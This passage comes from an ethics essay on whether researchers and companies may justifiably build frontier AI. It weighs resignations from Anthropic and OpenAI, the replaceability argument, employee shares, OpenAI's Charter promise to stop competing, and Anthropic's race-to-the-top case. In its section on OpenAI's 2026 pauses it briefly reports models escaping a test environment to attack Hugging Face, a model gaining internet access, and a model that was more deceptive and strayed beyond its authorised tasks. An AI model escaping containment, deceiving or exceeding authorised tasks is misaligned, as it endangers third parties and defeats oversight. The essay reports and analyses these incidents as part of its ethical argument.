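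Working there might still be impermissible even if the results are good. On this question, Carlsmith relies on a fairly strong intuition that several people he knows are right to work where they do, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic. This is rather weak support, since people easily think well of the choices of those they respect and are about to join. To guard against this bias, Carlsmith plans to keep in touch with people who hold other views. He also says he hopes to admit it and leave if he concludes that he was wrong to join.

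### Leaving, and staying

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, which says that neither company was acting responsibly. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to build the technology themselves.

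Coxon mainly disagrees with them about whether the alternative is fixed. He thought anyone who gambles in this way needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. He believed there might be one, because recent accidents had made it more realistic for American companies to agree to slow down. He asked researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". If staff can help bring about a slowdown, the replaceability argument leaves out an option, as a developer does when it compares only full speed and a complete halt.

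Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct about the danger, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Stanciuc takes him to accept that a company that stops hands the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger also said that the risks from current systems are low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). This fits his earlier view, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025, posted as evhub), that most models at the time were fairly well aligned but later ones were a serious worry.

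Whether Hubinger should leave depends on how the danger would change without him, so a 10% estimate of the total danger does not settle the question by itself. A high estimate is a reason to stay if his research reduces the danger, but it makes a job that increases the danger, however slightly, much harder to excuse.

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Only the fear of competitors is part of the replaceability argument. Commercial pressure explains why people carry on, but it doesn't show that the world is better off because they do.

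Joe Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes former colleagues who face almost exactly George's dilemma. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. He vouches for Hubinger's sincerity, noting that he worked on these problems long before language models made money. Benton himself was moving to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Unlike George, whose only alternative to the laboratory was unemployment, a safety researcher may be able to do useful work outside the companies. A fair comparison of staying and leaving has to include that work, as well as what the replacement would do in the old job.

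David Robinson announced his departure from OpenAI in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 product launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes passages in which he argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

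The replaceability argument seems to imply that Robinson should have stayed, since the next author might be less careful. But a careful report can make people trust a launch too much. If the problem is how the company works, a conscientious author may do more good by leaving and explaining why. Carlsmith worries about the same effect, and wrote his essay partly so that nobody would take his joining Anthropic as an endorsement of everything it does.

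Five days after Robinson's essay, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged staff to do as the title says. His work on deep learning helped to make present AI systems possible. Bengio accepts that insiders have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. He thinks, however, that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and he rejects each company's claim that it alone would use the technology morally. He also offers an alternative. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to the work of LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, and it was looking for people. (This gives him an interest in the answer too, though a much less lucrative one than a company's.)

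His most useful evidence is his own report that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. George could make the same mistake by persuading himself that his rival is more zealous than the rival is. If the true value of H is 50 but George puts it at 80 because he wants the job, he will take the job and do 60 units of harm, thinking that he is sparing the public 20.

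The belief that first justified taking the job can also come to justify almost any particular decision once someone is there. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes this at Anthropic, which he joined in 2024 and left about two years later. If you think your company will do more good than its competitors, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and it becomes easier to compromise on safety to do so. He was disturbed by how strong a reason people seemed to need before they would risk letting the company fall behind.

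### When everyone uses the argument

Suppose a thousand researchers at several companies think AI is advancing too fast, but each stays because she thinks a less careful person would take her place. Each may be right about her own case. But if they all quit at once, their employers might find it very hard to replace them. Each researcher treats the others' choices as fixed, although the others are using the same reasoning to make those choices.

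Carlsmith considers a version of this objection that compares the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does better if all hold back but each is tempted to go ahead. On this version, perhaps Anthropic should act on the policy it wants every participant to follow. Carlsmith answers that some participants say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This reply is reasonable for rival companies but less convincing for worried researchers, many of whom share training, friends and reasons for staying, and who could agree to act together.

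Staff at AI companies have begun to act together in a small way. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan's September article. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, and if only the most worried staff left, the least worried could end up in charge. A promise to stop work if enough colleagues do the same would avoid that problem, because nobody would have to act until the group was too large to replace easily.

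### A small share of a large risk

An employee may feel that she contributes too little for any of this to matter. Jonathan Glover tested that thought in 1975 with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village. On their first visit, each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a difference that any villager could notice, but the villagers still go hungry. It would be absurd to conclude that the bandits are no longer doing anything wrong.

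With risks, we can at least estimate the size of each person's share. Suppose a company with 5,000 staff adds one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. As before, that amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or an average of 16,000 for each employee. Suppose also that a researcher would lose 10 units of well-being by leaving, ten times what the niece would lose by giving up $10,000. Even with an M of 1,000, the researcher's loss counts as 10,000 units, equivalent to ten deaths. A prerogative would therefore let her add about one in 800 million to the risk, and the average employee's share is 1,600 times as large.

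She may reply that the average share is the wrong figure, because if she left, the company would replace her and the danger would be nearly the same. If so, her prerogative may permit her to stay, but on these figures only if her replacement cancels out more than 99.9% of the benefit of her leaving. Her defence therefore depends almost entirely on the replaceability argument and very little on her career.

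The reply is also suspicious because, if all 5,000 employees are replaceable, each can say that she adds almost nothing, and nobody is responsible for 80 million expected deaths. Each of Glover's bandits could say the same if another bandit were waiting to take his beans. It seems better to hold that people who knowingly work together on something dangerous share responsibility for it, and that their shares vary with what they do. A cook in the company canteen contributes so little to the danger that it would be odd to accuse her of harming anyone. Someone who plans or trains the most capable models can't claim to contribute so little, and if her work counted as harming people, a no-harm prerogative would not let her appeal to her own career at all to justify it.

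### Salaries and shares

Refusing would also be much harder on George than on most AI researchers, because his family is struggling. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. Someone who gives up such a job loses a lot of money, but she can probably find another that keeps her family comfortable, so her well-being falls much less than her income.

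A pure-cost prerogative has the awkward implication that the more an employer pays for dangerous work, the more danger an employee is permitted to help create, because she would lose more by leaving. A company could then widen its staff's moral permission by raising their pay. No one would accept the size of a hired killer's fee as an excuse for killing. The reward for taking part in something dangerous should count for little or nothing as an excuse for taking part. Other losses from leaving, such as uprooting one's children or losing the right to live in a country, are better excuses because what is lost is not a reward for the danger.

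An employee's shares also give her a reason to oppose a delay, because they may fall in value if the company slows down. They give her little reason to stay, since she usually keeps the shares she already owns when she leaves. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan 2026) reports that its prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". On the first day of trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters. Anthropic told its critics that it had sought to show that a developer can be careful and still succeed commercially.

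Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of that day and closer to $1 trillion nine days later. A $10 million holding would have fallen to roughly $5.7 million. A researcher with such a holding might reasonably expect to lose millions if she had to recommend a long delay.

In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, someone asked why he was comfortable taking shares when his job might require him to judge whether further training was safe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real but he would accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. He wanted to give some of the money away, but he also gave weight to his own security and freedom, to helping his family and perhaps to having children. "I care about both altruistic and non-altruistic values", he wrote. This is an unusually frank claim to a prerogative, but it extends only to keeping the money. Carlsmith said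 he did not want such interests to lead him to increase the risk.

Whether he can keep the two apart depends on how much money affects judgement. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of his shares influenced him very little compared with his friends, his status and his wish not to hurt people's feelings. A reader replied that not thinking about money is poor evidence that it has no influence. Both may be right, but bias from friends does not make bias from shares less of a problem.

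Many employees plan to give much of their wealth away. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls a recruiter asking whether he would pledge two-thirds of his shares, as all the co-founders had. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, a $10 million donation would save 2,000 people. On an impartial count, that would outweigh adding one in 4 million to the risk of killing everyone. This is 200 times as much risk as the researcher's own career could justify, but only an eighth of her average share of the risk. This justification also doesn't depend on a prerogative, because the benefit goes to strangers.

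An employee who pledges her shares to charity still has a reason to want the share price to stay high, perhaps a stronger one than someone who only wants a bigger house, since she believes that lives depend on it. The pledge makes her motives more generous, but it doesn't make her a neutral judge of whether the company should slow down. If she refused the shares, she would still have her salary and her friends at work to think about, but she could recommend a delay without reducing her own wealth or a charity's funding.

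## OpenAI's promise to stop competing: giving up a prerogative in advance

An employee who refuses her company's shares gives up a reward before it can affect her judgement. A company can do something similar by promising, while the sacrifice is still distant, to put other people first. OpenAI made such a promise in its Charter, a short statement of principles that dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI was then a nonprofit research laboratory.

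### Two commitments

In its Charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It also states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary manages something on another person's behalf and must put that person's interests ahead of her own. A trustee managing a child's inheritance, for example, may not sell the child's house cheaply to herself, though she may still take a holiday. A company with this duty to humanity could not give its own projects extra weight in decisions about AGI, though the word "primary" leaves room for lesser duties to staff and investors.

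The other commitment responds to a worry that the last stage of AGI development might become a race, with no time for proper precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project".

OpenAI also says in the Charter that it will try to build AGI itself but will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to do so. On that account, losing to a careful rival would not damage the mission. OpenAI would lose only the chance to be the one who builds AGI. This is the kind of interest that a prerogative protects, and OpenAI promised to set it aside. It promised to help the rival as well, as if the pianist had agreed to turn the pages at someone else's concert. (If organisations cannot hold prerogatives, the promise still matters, because it stops a company from acting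 on those of its founders and investors.)

### Deciding when to step aside

OpenAI has to stop competing only if a rival has the right values, which the Charter does not define, takes safety seriously, and is close to AGI while OpenAI is further away. OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" and leaves the details to an agreement with each project. At those odds, the rival could easily fail, so OpenAI would have to stop before it knew it had lost.

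OpenAI named no outside judge, so the decision rests with a company that has a strong interest in finding its rivals careless or far from succeeding. If independent experts put a rival's chance of success at 60% and OpenAI puts it at 45%, OpenAI can keep competing without admitting that it has broken its promise. In a close race, which leaves the least time for precautions, each company can also believe that it is ahead.

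The promise does little for a rival that falls behind because it is careful. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Such a delay is evidence of the caution OpenAI said it would reward, but it also makes Anthropic less likely to get close to AGI first.

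The promise was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the company's restructuring, reviewed OpenAI's commitments. The campaign asked OpenAI to confirm that it still accepts the promise and to describe any preparations for keeping it, because the company had given little public sign of how it regards the obligation. The campaign did not argue that a rival had met the promise's conditions.

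Someone could argue that Anthropic has already met the conditions of OpenAI's promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview last summer that he expected the company to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If OpenAI is that close, a rival whose models are about as good probably has a better-than-even chance within two years. But OpenAI could use the same forecast to argue that it will finish first, in which case it owes Anthropic nothing. In April it told investors that its computing capacity gave it a key advantage over Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026). It could also deny that Anthropic is value-aligned. As long as OpenAI interprets the conditions itself, it may never find a rival that meets them.

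### What a promise changes

Suppose the pianist promises her neighbour on Friday that she will drive him to the hospital. Without the promise, her prerogative would let her stay at home and practise. Now she may not, because he has a claim on her. Losing a day of practice is no excuse, because she agreed to give that up.

Her promise can even require more of her than impartial morality would. If it turns out that the neighbour would lose only 8 units by missing the appointment, while she would lose 10 by driving him, practising would cause the smaller loss, but she still owes him the lift unless he releases her. She has an excuse only if keeping her word would require a far greater sacrifice than either of them had in mind, for example because her own child falls dangerously ill.

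By the same reasoning, losing revenue or its place among the leading companies would not justify OpenAI in refusing to step aside, since stopping involves those losses. And if Collins and Lawford-Smith are right that groups' duties to keep their promises are as strong as anyone's, being an organisation does not excuse OpenAI either.

It is less obvious who holds the claim. A promise normally needs a recipient, and OpenAI addressed the Charter to nobody in particular, so one might read it as a statement of intention that the company may freely revise. But "we commit" is the language of a promise, and some people may have joined or supported OpenAI because of those words. Delaware's attorney general can also press a claim on behalf of the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. In OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes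 review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), though it would be odd if one state's official could release OpenAI from a promise to everybody.

### A larger company in a more crowded race

In April 2026 OpenAI published a new set of principles that omit the promise to step aside. In them, according to an article on index.vn, the company describes itself as "a much larger force in the world" than before. Leaving the promise out of a later document does not cancel it, but OpenAI might argue that circumstances have changed so much since 2018 that the promise no longer applies.

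Growth is a poor reason for breaking the promise. A bigger company loses more by stopping, but it also contributes more to the race that the promise was meant to prevent. OpenAI also brought some of the pressure on itself. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more traditional for-profit business, according to The Fletcher School. OpenAI can't use that pressure as an excuse, just as someone who promises to help a neighbour on Saturday can't get out of it by later agreeing to work for a client that day.

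The number of competitors is a better reason not to stop. OpenAI seems to have had in mind a single careful project in the lead. If several companies are close to AGI and some of them are reckless, stopping for the careful one would leave the reckless ones in the race. Even then, OpenAI's staff and computers might help the careful company more than OpenAI's absence would help the reckless ones. The argument about competitors is also an impartial one about safety, so OpenAI's wish to be the one that builds AGI carries no weight in it.

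OpenAI accepted the Charter again in October 2025, when it was already a large company with powerful rivals, so any such argument can count only changes since then as unforeseen.

### How the law can set the weight

OpenAI accepted the Charter again as part of a restructuring intended to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company that adopts a public benefit as one of its aims. Delaware law requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and that public benefit, but it does not set how much weight each should get. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that the directors would have no primary duty to OpenAI's mission unless the company's certificate of incorporation gave them one.

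Suppose a release would earn shareholders $2 billion and cause $3 billion of expected harm to outsiders, with no other effects. The directors of an ordinary PBC might reject it or give the shareholders' gain enough weight to approve it. If they approved it, the outsiders could not sue to enforce the balancing requirement, because the law gives that right only to shareholders.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California barred OpenAI from this kind of balancing on safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, requires the PBC's certificate to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest", which seems to cover the company's ambitions and its employees' wealth too. The Delaware Department of Justice lists the same condition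 in almost the same words.

In Kagan's formula, this sets M at 0. Even under the strictest British disproportion factor, a company's costs count a tenth as much as other people's safety, whereas OpenAI's directors must give shareholders' losses no weight. In the example, they would have to reject the release.

The rule is less strict than it sounds, because the mission is to make AGI benefit humanity, and a delay may postpone some of the benefits. Money can also count as a means to the mission. OpenAI says in the Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence AGI's effects enough. A director who believes this can defend a risky release without mentioning shareholders, by saying that the revenue will keep the company at the cutting edge. The rule excludes an appeal to a prerogative but permits the impartial argument for staying ahead, and it may be hard for anyone,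 including the director, to tell which of the two is motivating the decision.

It also matters what counts as a safety issue, and Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The promise to stop competing appears in the Charter under the heading "Long-term safety", which suggests that the board would have to disregard shareholders' losses when deciding whether to keep the promise. If OpenAI treated the decision as business strategy, the board would weigh those losses in the ordinary balancing.

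The Charter is legally weaker than the rule about shareholders. Under Delaware's terms, the PBC will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission, and California's terms require the company to publish them. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". But Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation and concludes that it does not legally bind the PBC.

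The wording of the mission has also caused concern. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax filing released in November 2025, after using it in every earlier filing. This probably makes little difference to the directors' duties, because the agreement with California refers to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and a system that killed people would conflict with a mission to benefit them even without the word "safely".

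### Who applies the rule

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the PBC's directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds permit it, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the PBC's board.

However, the Foundation has its own financial interest. After the restructuring it owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. Like the employee who has pledged her shares to charity, the Foundation can want a high share price for unselfish reasons.

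Its directors also have divided loyalties. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the agreement, reports that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors do not also sit on the PBC's board: Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026. The other nine must consider only the mission when they discuss safety, but balance it against shareholders' financial interests when they discuss anything else. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any year.

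*Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company he helped found, produced some evidence of how the committee works. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, had delayed others by asking for more information, and had met no resistance. This shows that the committee does intervene, although nobody outside the company knows why it did so. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave a less reassuring account. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, he replied that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation.

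### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed the tests three days later.

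Because of this and other incidents, the campaign rates OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors consider only the mission. The evidence is indirect. Carelessness does not show that anyone was thinking of shareholders, and the rule applies to directors, but staff seem to have made these decisions. A board that cared only about humanity could still fail to learn what its engineers were doing. Even so, a rule about what directors may consider gives the public little protection if the important choices never reach the board.

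OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company classes as critical. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

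A second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

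These decisions show that a leading company can stop for a while and survive, although OpenAI says that pausing hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). They are weaker evidence that OpenAI gives shareholders no weight. A company that cared only about profit might also stop training after its models had attacked another firm, because it could be liable for the next attack. It might hold back a deceptive model because customers would not want one. A pause of less than two weeks is also very different from ceasing to compete, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

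In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes more lasting changes. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's September paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. It calls full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". These precautions are real, but they do not solve the problem that arose at Brookhaven if the institution that wants to proceed also writes the argument for proceeding. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI was revising its safety rules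 in response to a serious incident, though such rules are meant to be ready beforehand.

Altman has also asked other companies to slow down, and in September he discussed a coordinated, voluntary pause with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported this sceptically, noting that OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing capacity. A company already short of capacity may sacrifice less than it appears to by pausing some of its training.

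In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Landymore compares this to a satirical headline, since Altman runs one of the companies leading AI development. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI cannot slow its rivals by itself, and a company that stops alone may only change which company leads.

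But the proposal would require much less of OpenAI than the Charter does. The 2018 promise came from a fear of competition in the last stages of development, and it requires OpenAI to give way to a careful rival whether or not anyone else does the same. In the new post, Altman and Brockman praise competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power. They want rules that bind every leading company, so if one refuses, OpenAI can say that holding back alone would be pointless. They do make one commitment that doesn't depend on other companies. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would go without superintelligence altogether if building it meant giving up human control of the future. As with the Charter, they do not say who, other than OpenAI, would decide whether a particular system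 meant giving up that control.

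## Anthropic's case for building at the frontier: an impartial argument or a partial one

Anthropic's leaders defend its work by arguing that everybody is safer with the company than without it, not by asking for extra weight for its own projects.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) says he once wondered whether to work on AI at all. People around him talked as if building it carried a fixed chance of disaster. He came to think that the chance depended on how carefully the builders worked and whether they would hold a model back when something looked wrong. In his view, a careful company could make its own systems less dangerous and also change other companies through what he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies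 nearly always take more interest in the practice.

The argument assumes that somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. Amodei thinks stopping is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic makes a similar assumption in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the model should act and why. The company argues there that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Commercial success matters because it pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms.

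The central claim is therefore that

total risk with Anthropic < total risk without Anthropic.

Suppose that without Anthropic there would be a 20% chance of AI killing everyone. The company's research and example reduce this by 4 percentage points, and its own systems add 1, which leaves 17%. But Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If that acceleration adds 2 points, the total is 19% and the argument succeeds, but if it adds 5, the total is 22% and the argument fails. Nobody has measured any of these numbers.

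If the claim is true, Anthropic doesn't need a prerogative, because its work passes the test with M at 1. If the claim is false, a prerogative is very unlikely to justify the work. On the earlier figures, even with an M of 1,000, a founder for whom losing the company would be as bad as dying could justify imposing a risk of at most one in eight million on everyone, and the 2 extra percentage points of risk in the example are 160,000 times that.

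Amodei also counts the benefits of AI. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. An impartial argument should count cures, but if powerful AI is coming anyway, most of the cures are coming too. Anthropic can take credit only for cures that are better or arrive sooner because of its work, and getting them sooner usually requires the faster progress that Amodei now thinks is dangerous.

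### Leading, following and waiting

Instead of not existing, Anthropic could do much the same safety research while staying slightly behind the leader. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from there, though less powerfully. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to do both. If the risk were 20% without Anthropic, 19% with Anthropic in the lead and 16% with Anthropic in second place, the argument would justify the company's existence but not its lead, which adds 3 percentage points of risk.

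Anthropic once seemed more willing to let other developers lead. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, a LessWrong post by the critic rahulxyz (2026), quotes Amodei as saying on a podcast some years ago that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. In the comments on *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, an early statement of the company's strategy, one reader credits Anthropic with not releasing Claude before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although it could have and would probably have gained a lot of investment.

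A lead could also reduce the risk by giving a company time to stop and do safety research before anyone overtakes it. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that this is the real plan. It says the company will race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead to do alignment research, and then gamble on a "pivotal act", a drastic step that ends the danger from other people's AI. Amodei denies that the race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

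CA23 calls the strategy deeply flawed but also defends it. There are very few other fully worked-out plans for making humanity safe in the long run, and this one might even be optimal if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible. Anthropic's models are less misaligned in ordinary use than OpenAI's, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. Commercial success also helps it influence policy. But CA23 predicts that the company will have a lead of less than a month to use for safety work. If making the system safe takes six months, a rival will catch up with at least five months of that work left.

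People inside and outside Anthropic disagree about how long aligning superintelligence will take. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* estimates a 15% chance that it will require a pause of ten years or more. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic put the chance at about 5% and agreed that this was a crux of the disagreement. If the pause has to last ten years, a lead of a few months is nearly useless. The piece also suggests that Anthropic's employees may have biased reasons for thinking the risk is low. If the true chance is 15% and Anthropic uses 5%, it underestimates this danger threefold, and its effective multiplier is three times what it believes.

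### When the two arguments agree

A company that believes its success makes the world safer can pursue that success as hard as any other company. More revenue pays for more safety research, and taking a customer from a careless rival weakens the rival. Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, observes that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence "to aggressively favor its business". An impartial company and one that gives itself extra weight might therefore make the same decisions for years, and outsiders could not tell them apart by their sincerity, since both can be sincere.

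In Claude's constitution, Anthropic says it does not want Claude to value the company's commercial success for its own sake. Claude should take into account legal, financial or reputational harm that its own conduct might do to Anthropic, but should otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. If Claude would help a journalist with a critical story about another company, it should help with one about Anthropic. This fits the impartial argument, in which revenue matters only as a means. But these instructions are for Claude, and the company's directors could still favour Anthropic in their own decisions.

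The difference between an impartial argument and a partial one should show when safety conflicts with Anthropic's own position, for example if a safer rival could take its place or a precaution would greatly weaken it. It should also show in whether Anthropic tries to end the race it gives as its reason for building.

### A safer rival

If Anthropic cares only that the leading developer is careful, it should be glad to lose to a more careful one. OpenAI promised in its Charter to help such a rival. A company relying on a prerogative could admit that the rival was safer and still try to beat it.

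A company that thinks it is the most careful in the industry may never believe it faces this choice, so the evidence is indirect. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, published nine criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. One was that the company had said "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Taken literally, the comment contradicts his footnote and would give Anthropic a reason to resist being overtaken by anyone, however careful.

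The more the race to the top leads other companies to copy Anthropic's best practices, the less it should matter which company is ahead. So Anthropic can't easily claim both that it has greatly improved its rivals and that it would be a disaster for one of them to win.

A public promise to step aside under stated conditions, with an outside judge deciding when they are met, would be better evidence than any of this. It would also partly answer critics who object more to Anthropic's power than to its motives. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 as the company sold shares to the public, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and rejects what it calls the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

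The signatories include several moral philosophers, among them Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny. They also include campaigners for a pause and at least one prominent opponent of slowing down, Guillaume Verdon, so they almost certainly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Their statement is too short to show that the world would be safer without Anthropic. But even if Amodei's argument is sound, it does not answer Maheshwari and Nyholm's worry about domination.

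### Costs the company has accepted

Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in hacking. In the meantime, it gave access only to a few partner organisations, for defensive security work. Amodei said the wait had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. He also said Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company.

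The list also included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law SB 53, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, its clash with the US Department of War and its contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and does not think any of them was a devious scheme, but he believes that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

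The delay to Mythos is probably the best evidence, because the company gave up revenue and part of the lead on which its whole strategy depends. But a company can withhold a model from customers without slowing down its research. Calvin complained that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended the framework on grounds of flexibility.

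Large sacrifices also fail to show that a company is impartial. Suppose Anthropic would lose 10 units by delaying. If the delay would prevent a loss of 60 units to other people, even a company with an M of 5 must delay. The two standards disagree only when others would lose between 10 and 50 units. A list of Anthropic's most admirable or worst decisions therefore can't show which standard it follows. The most informative evidence is whether it took precautions that would have helped others somewhat more than they set Anthropic back.

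Anthropic's latest sacrifice is small. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI will reach a critical level of capability after six more generations of Claude, so the waits would total 84 days.

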